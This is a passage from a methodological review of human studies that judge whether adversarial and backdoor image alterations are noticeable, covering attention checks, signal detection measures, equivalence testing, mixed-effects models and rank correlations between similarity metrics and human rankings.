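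This much screening removes a large share of the sample. Of the 128 people invited to the first experiment, 17 failed the colour-vision test, 16 failed the comprehension test and 5 failed the later attention checks. Another 16 left or had technical problems, which left 74. For each of the last four experiments, the published numbers of included and excluded people add up to more than the number invited, so readers can't work out exactly how many people dropped out at each step.

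### Attention checks and the Mechanical Turk trial

Liu and colleagues first planned to run their study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They tried the side-by-side task with 200 questionnaires, paid $0.50 for each, and admitted only workers whose earlier clients had approved more than 95% of their work. Every questionnaire contained four control pairs, two of identical images and two of completely different images.

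An attentive person would answer "different" for almost none of the identical pairs and almost all of the others. The workers answered "different" about half of the time for both. To see how bad this is, suppose that a share $g$ of the answers are coin flips and that the rest are correct. The rates of "different" answers on the two kinds of control pair would then be

$$\text{identical pairs: } \frac{g}{2}, \qquad \text{different pairs: } 1 - \frac{g}{2} .$$

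Both rates can be close to 50% only if $g$ is close to 1, so nearly all of the answers were random. Without the control pairs, the researchers would have seen a detection rate near 50% and might have concluded that half of the alterations escape notice.

Throwing out the questionnaires with wrong control answers wouldn't have saved the trial. Someone who guesses gets all four control pairs right one time in 16, so about a dozen of 200 random questionnaires would have passed. Liu and colleagues blamed fraudulent workers or bots and switched from Mechanical Turk to students. But the platform can be useful. Sen and colleagues used it to measure just-noticeable differences, after excluding everyone who failed an attention check.

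SCOOTER mixes six checks into the 100 images that people rate. Three are photographs distorted so heavily that anyone would call them modified. The other three have an instruction written on the image that tells the participant which answer to choose. SCOOTER excludes participants who fail two or more checks. Someone who picks among the five answers at random has a 2/5 chance of passing each distorted image and a 1/5 chance of passing each written instruction, which leaves less than a 1% chance of avoiding exclusion.

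The checks all appear in the first three-quarters of the images, so they can't detect people who stop paying attention near the end. The written instructions stop simple scripts, but a bot using an AI model that can read images could follow them.

Researchers can also look for signs of carelessness in the answers. Fazlija and colleagues suggest excluding people who average 2.5 seconds or less per image, give the same answer 11 or more times in a row, or vary their ratings unusually little or unusually much. They also tried combinations of milder rules on their first three experiments, which changed the average rating by only about 0.015 points for altered images and 0.04 for untouched images, on a scale that spans four points. Speed is a poor sign of carelessness within this range of speeds, since people who finished faster tended to give more accurate ratings.

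### Images, display and viewing time

The untouched images used as controls must not have flaws that participants could mistake for tampering. Fazlija and colleagues started from the ImageNet photographs that their classifier recognised with the highest confidence and wanted three clean ones for each of 1,000 categories. They could use the first three as they were in only 447 categories. In the rest, they had to crop or replace photographs because of watermarks, coloured borders, filters and similar flaws.

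They also decided against the widely used image set from a 2017 adversarial-attack competition, partly because some of its photographs look edited. M-Attack-V2 uses source photographs from that set in its experiments, so the photographs themselves may have caused some of the false alarms in its user study. But cleaning a dataset also makes the test less realistic, because real datasets contain watermarks and odd filters, and an altered image probably stands out more without them.

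The choice of altered images matters just as much. Fazlija and colleagues noticed that two recolouring attacks, NCF and cAdv, produced more conspicuous changes in their study than in the sample images of the original papers. They suggest that the original papers may have shown favourable examples, or that the difference may come from the classifier under attack. They attacked a classifier trained to resist small alterations, which may take stronger changes to fool. The same attack can therefore be more or less noticeable depending on the model it targets.

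SCOOTER draws images at random for each participant so that a few unusual pictures don't decide the result. Each participant rates 50 untouched photographs from a pool of 2,966 and 50 images altered by a single attack. Each attack has its own group of participants, and comparing the groups shows how much the surrounding images affect the ratings. Untouched photographs from the same pool were rated 1.03 on average by people who saw them among NCF's garish recolourings, but only 0.59 by people who saw them among the subtler images of AdvPP, one of the regenerating attacks. Researchers therefore can't measure false alarms once and reuse the figure for every attack.

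Display size affects how visible the changes to an image are. Liu and colleagues shrank ImageNet pictures to 200 by 200 pixels. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, so noise that raises one pixel's value and lowers the next one's partly cancels out. They enlarged the tiny images from their other collections to four times the original size and added a white border, which makes single pixels easier to see. Fazlija and colleagues kept most photographs at their original dimensions. They admitted only people on desktop or laptop computers and asked them to set the screen to full brightness, switch off blue-light filters and take off tinted glasses, but they could not control screen resolution.

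Participants in both studies worked at their own pace. In the study by Liu and colleagues, students took a median of 91 seconds for 20 pairs, or about 4.6 seconds per pair. With single images and clean examples for reference, the median was 66 seconds, or 3.3 seconds per image. SCOOTER's participants averaged between 5.9 and 6.6 seconds per image in four experiments, but more than 8 seconds in the two where altered and untouched images were hardest to tell apart. A time limit would have cut off this extra scrutiny and might have lowered detection. SCOOTER also lets participants change earlier ratings, so someone who discovers a telltale flaw late in the study can check for it in images already rated.

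### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

Small studies inside attack papers differ in most of these respects, as a comparison of three papers shows.

| Study | Question | Participants | Altered images found | Expected from random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Which of these five is altered? | 20 people, briefed on typical triggers | 19.8% | 20% |
| Dutta and Zhang | Left, right, both clean or both adversarial? | 28 people with a machine-learning background | 4.2% for the new patch, 94.5% for an older method | 25% |
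| M-Attack-V2 paper, first test | Is this image perturbed or clean? | ten groups, told to look for alterations | 42% with changes of up to 16 levels, 27.4% with up to 8 | 50% |
| M-Attack-V2 paper, second test | Which 20 of these 40 look most altered? | ten people, told that half were altered | from about 30% to 84%, depending on the attack | 50% |

The patch of Dutta and Zhang has the lowest detection rate, well below that of the backdoor of Xiang and colleagues, but this doesn't show that the patch is harder to notice, because only the backdoor test forces people to guess. In the test of Dutta and Zhang, a person who notices nothing would answer "both clean" every time and find 0% of the altered images. In the test of Xiang and colleagues, the same person would have to guess and would find 20%. Someone who notices one alteration in ten would find 10% in the first test and 28% in the second,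 because guessing adds a fifth of the remaining 90%. The backdoor's rate of 19.8% is therefore what one would expect if people saw nothing.

The 27.4% from M-Attack-V2 is harder to interpret, because there is no fixed chance level when people judge single images. Someone who sees no alterations might flag 5% of the images if they are cautious, or 40% if they are suspicious. The drop from 42% to 27.4% also doesn't account for the extra mistakes that participants made on clean images at the lower limit.

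The studies also differ in how well they rule out inattention. Xiang and colleagues tested 200 groups of five images from each of three collections, and people missed the altered image between 79.5% and 80.8% of the time. Twenty people clicking at random would have produced almost the same figures. The researchers don't mention including any groups with an obvious alteration, which would have shown whether participants were trying. Dutta and Zhang did have such a check. Half of their pairs contained a patch made with an older method, and people detected 94.5% of these patches, which shows that they were looking carefully.

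In Dutta and Zhang's study, every pair contained an altered image, so "both clean" was never correct, and the study couldn't measure how often people raise false alarms when both images are clean. The conspicuous patches may also have taught participants to expect conspicuous changes, which would make them more willing to accept subtle ones as clean. The gap between 4.2% and 94.5% is far too large for this effect to explain entirely, so it is good evidence that the new patches are much harder to notice than the old ones. But the 4.2% detection rate can't be assumed to hold in another study.

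### What a study should report

Fazlija and colleagues organise their safeguards around ten threats to online data identified in Aguinis, Villamor and Ramani's 2021 review of Mechanical Turk research. Each threat suggests something readers need to know about a study.

| Threat | Safeguard in SCOOTER | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Inattentive participants | six attention checks, a study of about 18 minutes | the checks and how many people failed them |
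| False claims about oneself | tests of colour vision and comprehension | failures in each test |
| Self-selection, since volunteers may differ from the public | filters on Prolific | age, sex and country of the participants |
| People dropping out | short duration, fair pay | how many people started and how many finished |
| Uneven command of English | language filter, comprehension test | the language requirement |
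| Priming or earlier experience with such studies | standard texts for advertisement and instructions | the full instructions and example images |
| Participants talking to each other | removal of overly hard screening images, so that rejected people don't warn others off | any changes to the screening during the study |
| Bots | instructions written on images | the platform and the checks against bots |
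| Answers chosen to please | filtering people without advertising the criteria | how the researchers found their participants |
| A sense of unfair treatment | advance notice of the checks, partial pay for excluded people | the pay, including for those excluded |

SCOOTER follows these safeguards unevenly. Its advertisement template lists normal colour vision and fluent English as requirements, although Fazlija and colleagues chose Prolific partly because it can filter people without announcing the criteria. They also report that participants had a median age of 29 and were disproportionately South African, but that no age group contradicted the overall results.

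The ten threats mostly concern the participants. To interpret a detection rate, readers also need information about the task:

- the exact question and all the possible answers
- how many images were altered, and how many the participants believed were altered
- how the researchers chose the images, and which model the attack had to fool
- the display size and the viewing time
- the results for untouched images and for any obviously altered ones

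## When do the answers show that people did not notice?

A detection rate counts only the altered images that people flag, so a participant who flags every image scores 100% without looking. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a user study in which 330 participants each judged 50 bird photographs one at a time, four out of five of them altered. Someone who called all 50 altered would have had a detection rate of 100% and an accuracy of 80%.

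The paper guards against this by plotting how often people flagged the untouched photographs beside the rates for changes of up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. At 8 levels, participants flagged more than 80% of the altered photographs, compared with only 27.4% at the same limit in the first M-Attack-V2 test. Part of the gap may be because changes were easier to spot in the bird study, where participants saw an example at 8 levels beforehand and could compare five versions of each photograph. But one group may also have been more willing to say "altered", and detection rates alone can't separate the two explanations.

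### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology and statistics, separates them with two counts. A hit is an altered image that a person flags, and a false alarm is an untouched image that a person flags. The hit rate $H$ is the same as the detection rate, and $F$ is the false-alarm rate.

The theory assumes that every image gives the viewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Impressions of untouched images vary along a bell curve. Impressions of altered images follow a curve of the same width, shifted towards "suspicious". The viewer flags an image when the impression exceeds a personal cutoff. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations:

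$$d' = z(H) - z(F) .$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. The criterion $c$ describes where the cutoff lies relative to the midpoint between the curves:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(H) + z(F)\big] .$$

A positive $c$ means that the viewer is reluctant to flag images, and a negative $c$ means that the viewer flags them readily.

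Suppose a cautious participant flags 50% of the altered images and 16% of the untouched ones, while a suspicious participant flags 84% and 50%. Both have a $d'$ of about 1. The second participant's detection rate is 34 points higher only because that participant has a lower cutoff for flagging an image. If someone flags altered and untouched images equally often, $d'$ is 0, whatever the rate.

The formula doesn't work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because $z$ is then infinite. Researchers usually adjust such rates to be slightly above 0% or slightly below 100%. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (2019) does this when it uses $d'$ to measure how well neural networks detect faint patterns.

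### Detection with and without clean examples

Liu and colleagues report hit rates and false-alarm rates but not $d'$. The values below are calculated from their averages for the two questionnaires that showed one suspect image at a time.

| Altered images | Clean examples shown? | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | yes | 62.2% | 12.46% | 1.46 |
| All attacks | no | 67.9% | 23.70% | 1.18 |
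| Warping attack (WaNet) | yes | 17.8% | 12.46% | 0.23 |
| Warping attack (WaNet) | no | 32.6% | 23.70% | 0.27 |

Without clean examples, people flagged 5.7 percentage points more of the altered images but also 11.2 points more of the untouched ones, and they got worse at telling the two apart. Their criterion dropped from 0.42 to 0.13, which means they had become more willing to flag any image.

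Liu and colleagues had expected auditors without references to be the weakest. From the higher detection rate, they concluded that this was wrong and rejected the claim that altered images easily escape novices who don't know the dataset. They also noticed the extra false alarms, and explained that such auditors "get more aggressive". Their conclusion holds in a narrow sense, because people without references were more likely to flag an altered image. But the higher detection rate doesn't mean they were better at telling altered images from untouched ones, and the averages suggest they were worse.

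The warping attack lost little stealth without clean examples, although its detection rate rose from 17.8% to 32.6%. $d'$ barely changed, so almost all of the increase came from people's greater readiness to flag images. In both conditions, people could hardly tell the warped images from untouched ones.

The side-by-side questionnaire, with 75.9% hits and 5.23% false alarms, doesn't belong in this table because people judged the difference between two images, and the theory has a different formula for that task. Applying the formula above to these rates would give a number that is not comparable with the others.

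### What the averages can distort

The calculation pools all participants, attacks and image collections. Because $z$ is nonlinear, a $d'$ calculated from an average generally differs from the average of the separate $d'$ values.

The false-alarm rate stayed below 5.5% in every ImageNet questionnaire but was much higher for MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on colourful backgrounds. People flagged 30.3% of the untouched MNIST-M images when they had clean examples and 48.8% when they had none.

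Suppose that a study used only these two collections in equal parts, that ImageNet's false-alarm rate was 5.5%, and that people's true $d'$ was 1.5 for both collections in both conditions. Averaging the rates before calculating $d'$ would give 1.30 with clean examples and 1.12 without them. Sensitivity would seem to fall by 0.18 although it had not changed, because the two collections' false-alarm rates are further apart without clean examples. The real averages show a fall of 0.28, so pooling could account for a good part of it. The example probably overstates the problem, since it uses the two most extreme collections and leaves out the other four. Establishing how much discrimination really fell would require calculating $d'$ separately for each collection and participant.

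Averaging over attacks has a similar effect because it mixes patches that nearly everyone flagged with warps that hardly anyone flagged. The warping attack's low $d'$ is less affected, although its false-alarm rate is still calculated from untouched images in all six collections.

### What people would score by chance

Some tasks fix the score of a person who sees nothing. If one of $m$ images is altered and people must pick it, guessing finds it in a share $1/m$ of cases. That is 50% with two images and 20% with five, where guessers miss the altered image 80% of the time. If people notice the alteration in a share $q$ of cases and guess in the rest, the share they find is

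$$p = q + \frac{1-q}{m}, \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{mp - 1}{m - 1} .$$

With five images, a find rate of 40% therefore means that people noticed the alteration a quarter of the time.

When people judge images one at a time, the baseline for their detection rate is their false-alarm rate, or how often they flag comparable unaltered images. Researchers can still fix the chance level for overall accuracy at 50% by showing equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, because someone who flags every image, flags none or flips a coin will then average that score.

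*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022) describes a balanced test of this kind. The researchers altered images to disturb the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain that helps recognise objects. Fifty people saw pairs of images and reported whether the two were identical. At one faint level of alteration, they were right 51% of the time. The researchers estimated true and false detection rates for each altered image and corrected for bias. Every tenth trial was an attention check with two obviously different pictures.

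An extra answer option can make it unclear how often people would be right by guessing. In *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) altered photographs of faces so that image generators could not learn to imitate the person. They showed 26 volunteers pairs of an original and an altered photograph and asked which was altered, with the options "first", "second" and "both images are the same". The volunteers were right 88.3% of the time when pixel values could change by up to 16 levels, 60.8% at 8 levels and 35% at 4 levels. Xu and colleagues call 35% identical to chance because there were three options.

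But one-third is the right baseline only if people pick among all three options at random. Every pair contained an altered photograph, so, as in Dutta and Zhang's study, someone who saw no difference and said so each time would score 0%. Someone who always guessed between "first" and "second" would score about 50%. A score of 35% could come from people who noticed nothing and often guessed, or from people who noticed the alteration in about a third of the pairs and answered "same" for the rest.

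The number of wrong picks would help decide between these readings, but the published error rate combines them with "same" answers. If people chose the wrong photograph about as often as the right one, they were probably guessing, whereas if they almost never chose it, they saw something. Xu and colleagues also report a mean Z-score of −0.39 at 4 levels and take it to confirm that the photographs were indistinguishable. That score is almost exactly $z(0.35)$, so it adds little to the 35%. A score of zero would also mean 50% correct, not a complete failure to notice.

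### Why "no significant difference" is not proof

Even with the right baseline, researchers must decide how close to it a result has to be. They commonly run an ordinary significance test and call the alteration invisible if the difference from the baseline is not statistically significant. This test assumes there is no difference and rejects that assumption only when the data strongly contradict it. A small or noisy study rarely produces such data, so it tends to make the attack look successful.

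Suppose people see 25 groups of five images and find the altered one in 5 groups. That is exactly the 20% expected from guessing, so no test will show a difference from guessing. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 41%. If the true rate were 41%, then by the formula above, people would have noticed the alteration in about a quarter of the groups.

Xiang and colleagues call their result "statistically indistinguishable from random guessing" and conclude that their triggers are effectively imperceptible, but they don't report a test or say how large a difference would matter. Their data may support the conclusion better than this argument does. If each of the 20 participants judged all 200 groups from a collection, there were 4,000 answers per collection. If those answers were independent, a 90% interval would extend about one percentage point either side of the result, narrow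 enough to rule out all but very rare detections. The interval should be wider in practice because answers from the same person, or about the same image, tend to be similar. Whatever its width, it can't rule out that participants were guessing because they weren't trying.

### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by starting from the assumption that the difference is too large. Fazlija and colleagues build SCOOTER around such a test. They define an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings of altered and untouched images differ by no more than a tolerance:

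$$|D| \le 0.2, \qquad D = \mu_{\text{real}} - \mu_{\text{modified}} ,$$

where $\mu_{\text{real}}$ is the average rating of untouched images and $\mu_{\text{modified}}$ that of altered ones, on the scale from −2 to 2. The procedure, known as two one-sided tests or TOST, dates from a 1987 paper by Schuirmann on whether two medicines reach the bloodstream to the same extent. It has three steps:

1. Choose the margin before looking at the results, here 0.2 rating points in either direction.
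2. Test the hypothesis that $D$ is below −0.2, meaning that altered images look more real than untouched ones by more than the margin. Separately, test the hypothesis that $D$ is above 0.2, meaning that they look less real by more than the margin.
3. Declare equivalence only if both tests reject their hypothesis, usually at the 5% level.

This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for $D$ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. In the following example, two studies find the same difference of 0.10 but with different precision.

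| Standard error of $D$ | Ordinary test for any difference | Test against $D < -0.2$ | Test against $D > 0.2$ | 90% interval | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | p = 0.01 | p < 0.001 | p = 0.006 | 0.03 to 0.17 | yes |
| 0.15 | p = 0.50 | p = 0.02 | p = 0.25 | −0.15 to 0.35 | not shown |

The imprecise study would make the attack look stealthier under the ordinary test, but the equivalence test reverses that result. The precise study shows a real difference that is within the margin, while the imprecise study can't rule out a difference of 0.35.

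Failing an equivalence test doesn't prove that people noticed the alteration, because the study may have been too small. The interval shows that they noticed only if it lies outside the margin, as it did for all six attacks in SCOOTER. An attacker has little reason to worry about the lower test, because an altered image that looks more real than an untouched one will usually get past an auditor. SCOOTER tests both sides because it is meant to measure whether altered and untouched images look alike.

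### Why the ratings need a mixed-effects model

A SCOOTER experiment in which 50 participants each rate 100 images yields 5,000 ratings, but these ratings are not independent. Some participants trust most images while others trust few, and some photographs look odd to nearly everyone. Participants also see different random selections, so one person may get more of the odd photographs than another.

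A mixed-effects model estimates the average difference while allowing for these habits and quirks. In a simple form, the rating that person $i$ gives to image $j$ is

$$R_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{ij} + u_i + v_j + \varepsilon_{ij} ,$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 for an altered image and 0 for an untouched one, $u_i$ is the person's general leniency, $v_j$ is how real the image tends to look, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining noise. The coefficient $\beta_1$ is the effect of the alteration, which is $-D$ in the notation above. Its standard error reflects the limited number of people and images, and the two one-sided tests use it.

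A seventh SCOOTER experiment, again with 50 participants, shows how much this matters. It tested an attack that had produced only 108 usable images. The two published p-values imply a standard error of about 0.21. If the ratings had been independent, the standard error could have been at most 0.06, even with answers spread as widely as the scale allows. At 0.21, even an observed difference of zero would have failed the equivalence test, with a p-value of about 0.17 in each of the two one-sided tests. The observed difference was about one rating point, so the attack would have failed in a more precise study too. But the experiment could not have shown equivalence even for a perfect attack. Recruiting more people would have helped only up to a point, because 108 images are a small sample of what the attack can produce.

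### Where the margin and the sample of 50 come from

Fazlija and colleagues derived both numbers from their first three experiments, which tested the recolouring attacks SemanticAdv, cAdv and NCF. For each attack, they drew 50 million random subsets of 50 participants and calculated each subset's average ratings.

| Attack | Participants | Average rating of untouched images | Standard deviation across subsets | Lowest and highest subset average |
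|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 74 | 0.921 | 0.036 | 0.748 and 1.114 |
| cAdv | 61 | 0.919 | 0.026 | 0.800 and 1.053 |
| NCF | 61 | 1.029 | 0.028 | 0.912 and 1.174 |

The averages hardly varied between subsets, so Fazlija and colleagues concluded that 50 participants are enough. They based the margin on SemanticAdv's range, the widest of the three. Its most extreme subset lies 0.193 above the overall average, just under 0.2. The margin is meant to keep an attack from failing because of a difference that could arise between two groups of people rating untouched images.

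The small standard deviations are partly a product of the method. Any two subsets of 50 people from a pool of 61 share at least 39 members, so their averages are bound to be similar. If nobody appeared twice in a subset, correcting for this overlap gives standard deviations of about 0.06 for fresh samples of 50, roughly twice the published values. These are still small, but they describe only the average rating of untouched images. The equivalence test depends on how precisely the difference between altered and untouched images is measured. For a truly invisible attack to pass four times out of five, the standard error of that difference must be no more than about 0.07.

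The margin is less well justified than the sample size. It reflects the most extreme of 50 million subsets, more than five standard deviations from the average, rather than the typical fluctuations that Fazlija and colleagues say it accounts for. Fewer draws would probably have narrowed the range, and smaller subsets would probably have widened it. They also derived the margin from the same data they used to test the first three attacks, but the differences were too large for this to have changed the verdicts.

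More fundamentally, the procedure measures how much groups of raters vary, which is weak evidence of how large a difference matters to an auditor. An average difference of 0.2 could arise if every altered image looked very slightly less real, or if 95% of the altered images were rated just like untouched ones and the other 5% fell 4 points each, from "definitely real" to "definitely modified". In the second case, people would be certain that one altered image in twenty had been modified, yet the attack would still be within the margin. A better-supported margin would need evidence of how far an image's rating can fall before someone reviewing a dataset removes it, which the three experiments did not collect.

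## How is agreement between human and metric rankings measured?

Researchers rank the attacks from least to most often noticed by people, then rank them again from best to worst score on a similarity metric. They measure how closely the two orders match with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and near 0 for unrelated ones.

### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

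Spearman's $\rho$ depends on how far each attack's two positions lie apart. If $d_i$ is the difference between the positions of attack $i$, and neither list of $n$ attacks contains ties, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} .$$

Because the differences are squared, one large displacement lowers $\rho$ more than several small ones.

Kendall's $\tau$ looks at pairs of attacks. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same attack first, and discordant otherwise. With $n_c$ concordant and $n_d$ discordant pairs,

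$$\tau = \frac{n_c - n_d}{\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)} .$$

Without ties, the share of concordant pairs is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.4 means that the two rankings order 70% of the pairs the same way. On the same data, $\tau$ is usually closer to zero than $\rho$, so a $\rho$ from one study isn't comparable with a $\tau$ from another.

The better-known Pearson correlation measures how closely the data follow a straight line. Liu and colleagues avoided it because their data aren't normally distributed. There is also little reason to expect a straight line, because a detection rate can't exceed 100% while the MSE can keep growing. Researchers who use Pearson's correlation often fit an S-shaped curve first, to convert the metric's scores to the human scale. *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (Mohammadi, Jenadeleh et al., 2025) fits a curve with four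 adjustable parameters to 300 images. A curve like this fitted to only 23 attack settings could easily fit chance patterns.

### A calculation with five attacks

The following example uses five attacks from Liu and colleagues' side-by-side questionnaire. CW is a noise attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the model. The watermark and the square are patches.

| Attack | Detection rate | Human rank | Mean PSNR | PSNR rank | $d^2$ |
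|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | 23.3% | 1 | 44.32 dB | 1 | 0 |
| WaNet | 28.5% | 2 | 33.61 dB | 2 | 0 |
| Instagram filter | 98.6% | 3 | 12.57 dB | 5 | 4 |
| Watermark | 98.7% | 4 | 17.40 dB | 4 | 0 |
| Square | 98.9% | 5 | 19.01 dB | 3 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8, and seven of the ten pairs are concordant, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6, \qquad \tau = \frac{7-3}{10} = 0.4 .$$

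The human and metric rankings both start with the stealthiest attack, so agreement gives a positive correlation. Liu and colleagues instead correlate PSNR directly with the detection rate, so agreement gives a negative correlation, since images with higher PSNR should be detected less often.

Unlike Pearson's correlation, rank correlations don't depend on the scale a metric uses. MSE and PSNR carry nearly the same information on different scales, and they put these five attacks in the same order, so they have the same $\rho$ and $\tau$. But Pearson's correlation with the detection rate, ignoring the sign, is 0.95 for PSNR and only 0.67 for MSE.

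The three discordant pairs all come from the filter, the watermark and the square, whose detection rates lie within 0.3 percentage points of each other. The questionnaire produced 9,991 answers, about 90% of them on altered images, which is roughly 390 answers for each of the 23 settings. The standard error of a detection rate near 98.7% is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.987 \times 0.013}{390}} \approx 0.6 \text{ percentage points} .$$

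The whole gap of 0.3 points is about one answer in 390. A few different answers could have reversed the order of the three attacks, which would have made both $\rho$ and $\tau$ equal to 1. If the three were treated as tied, $\rho$ would be 0.89.

Even the order of CW and WaNet is uncertain, because their detection rates differ by 5.2 points with a standard error of about 3. The order is clear only for the six pairs that combine CW or WaNet with one of the three conspicuous attacks. PSNR orders all six correctly, so it does better here than a $\rho$ of 0.6 suggests.

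### Near-ties and the position of errors

Wu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Perceptually Weighted Rank Correlation Indicator for Objective Image Quality Assessment*, criticise both coefficients for assuming that people can put every pair in order. They asked 30 people which of two compressed photographs with almost equal human scores, 13.72 and 13.70, looked better, and the group split 16 to 14. A metric that reverses the order of their human scores loses as much $\tau$ as it would for an obvious mistake.

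The coefficients also weight errors at both ends of the ranking equally. In another example from Wu and colleagues, a mistake among the best images and a mistake among the worst both give a $\rho$ of 0.5 and a $\tau$ of 0.33. For stealth, errors among the least noticeable attacks matter more, because swapping two attacks that people catch 98.6% and 98.9% of the time makes little difference. A metric that swapped only CW and WaNet would have a $\rho$ of 0.9, higher than PSNR's, even though it misordered the only two of the five attacks that often escape notice.

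Wu and colleagues propose a weighted coefficient that largely ignores pairs of images whose human scores differ by less than a threshold. Among the remaining pairs, errors count more if they involve high-quality images or move an image far from its place in the human ranking. Because people vary in their sensitivity to differences between images, Wu and colleagues calculate the coefficient at many thresholds and plot it as a curve.

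### How the range of attacks changes the result

Near-ties and noisy answers tend to lower a correlation, while a wide mix of faint and glaring alterations raises it, because almost any metric can separate the extremes. Mohammadi and colleagues measured agreement on 300 compressed versions of five photographs. They used people's judgements to place each version on a scale of just-noticeable differences, where a typical viewer has a 50% chance of noticing a one-unit difference. The versions ranged from 0 to 3.8 units. The table gives Spearman's $\rho$ for all the versions and for those on either side of one unit.

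| Metric | All 300 images | 115 images up to 1 unit | 185 images above 1 unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (brightness only) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| SSIM | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| TOPIQ | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

All 27 metrics in the study had a higher $\rho$ on the full set than on either part. TOPIQ's $\rho$ was 0.76 overall, but among the images with the faintest changes, its ranking had almost no correlation with people's. This may be partly because participants saw only a cropped part of each photograph, while the metrics scored all of it. TOPIQ was among the metrics whose results depended most on this difference. Even so, a metric's correlation among faint alterations is more relevant than its overall correlation when choosing one for faint attacks.

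Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. Participants saw the original and the altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. Across the attacks and strengths, mean LPIPS correlated at 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. Some of that correlation is almost guaranteed, because making any attack stronger tends to raise both numbers. But a correlation this high also requires similar scores for equally noticeable attacks of different kinds, and the $\ell_2$ norm was less consistent in this respect than LPIPS.

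### Few attacks, many metrics

A correlation based on a few attacks is imprecise. Five attacks can come in 120 orders, of which 21 give a $\rho$ of 0.6 or more, so a metric that ordered them at random would do at least as well as PSNR 17.5% of the time. An approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation $r$ comes from calculating

$$\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

and converting both ends back with the hyperbolic tangent. For the five attacks, the interval runs from −0.60 to 0.97. Over all 23 settings, PSNR's correlation with side-by-side detection has a strength of 0.82, and the interval is about 0.62 to 0.92.

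Even the second interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes independent settings. Several of the noise attacks are refinements of FGSM, and two of the five patches are black-and-white squares of the same size.

It is easier to enlarge a sample by adding images than by adding attacks. For each altered image, Fazlija and colleagues compared its average human rating with how many of four other classifiers it fooled. The 95% interval for $\rho$ ran from −0.178 to 0.066 for the 241 images from AdvPP, and from −0.070 to 0.021, less than half as wide, for the 1,839 images from NCF.

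To decide whether one metric is better than another, researchers need to test the difference between their correlations. Both correlations use the same human scores, so they tend to rise and fall together. The Meng–Rosenthal–Rubin test, which Mohammadi and colleagues use, allows for this:

$$Z = (z_1 - z_2)\sqrt{\frac{n-3}{2(1-r_{12})\,h}} .$$

Here $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the two correlations after the artanh conversion, $r_{12}$ is the correlation between the metrics, and $h$ is a correction calculated from all three correlations. In Liu and colleagues' side-by-side test, the correlation with human rankings has an absolute value of 0.82 for PSNR and 0.79 for MSE, and the correlation between the two metrics has an absolute value of 0.92. This gives a $Z$ of about 0.6, far below the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. With 300 images, Mohammadi and colleagues could distinguish a $\rho$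 of 0.960 from one of 0.944, though their images also came from only five photographs.

Testing many metrics creates another problem, because the winner may just be lucky. Suppose that 24 metrics had nothing to do with human perception or with each other. The chance that at least one would still pass a test at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{24} \approx 71\% .$$

With 23 attacks, the best of these useless metrics would typically reach a correlation of about 0.45, positive or negative. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of metrics protects against this by raising the correlation needed from about 0.41 to 0.61. Real metrics overlap a great deal, so the danger is smaller than in this example.

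A second dataset can help show whether a metric agreed best with people by luck. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several networks as the basis for LPIPS and kept AlexNet, an early image classifier, because it had the highest correlation with human judgments, 0.94. Choosing the best performer slightly inflates that figure. But Zhang and colleagues, who introduced LPIPS, had also found AlexNet best with different images, so luck is unlikely to explain the choice.

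### Comparing attacks and comparing images

Liu and colleagues correlate averages for whole attacks. Researchers can also correlate scores and human judgements across the individual images made by one attack, but a metric that agrees with people across attacks may not agree with them across images. Suppose people notice 20% of the images from one attack, all with an LPIPS near 0.1, and 90% of the images from another, all near 0.5. LPIPS orders the two attacks correctly, but the small variations around 0.1 may not indicate which of the first attack's images people notice. Someone choosing between attacks needs agreement across attacks, while someone using a metric to sort the images in a dataset needs agreement across images.

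Mixing different kinds of attack can reverse a correlation. In the questionnaire that showed clean examples, the $\ell_0$ norm had a $\rho$ of −0.35 with the detection rate over all attacks, but +0.74 among the noise attacks alone. The overall correlation is negative because people noticed patches more often than noise-based evasion attacks, although patches change far fewer pixels. Patches change about 6% of the pixels on average, and people flagged 89% of the patched images. Noise-based evasion attacks change most of the pixels, and people flagged 49% of those images.

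FSIM, a metric that compares edges and other local features, had a $\rho$ of −0.78 among noise attacks but only −0.03 over all attacks. A higher FSIM means a closer match, so a negative $\rho$ indicates agreement. Images with the small square patch of BadNets, a backdoor attack, scored as very close to the originals, with an average FSIM of 0.960, while FGSM's images averaged only 0.767.

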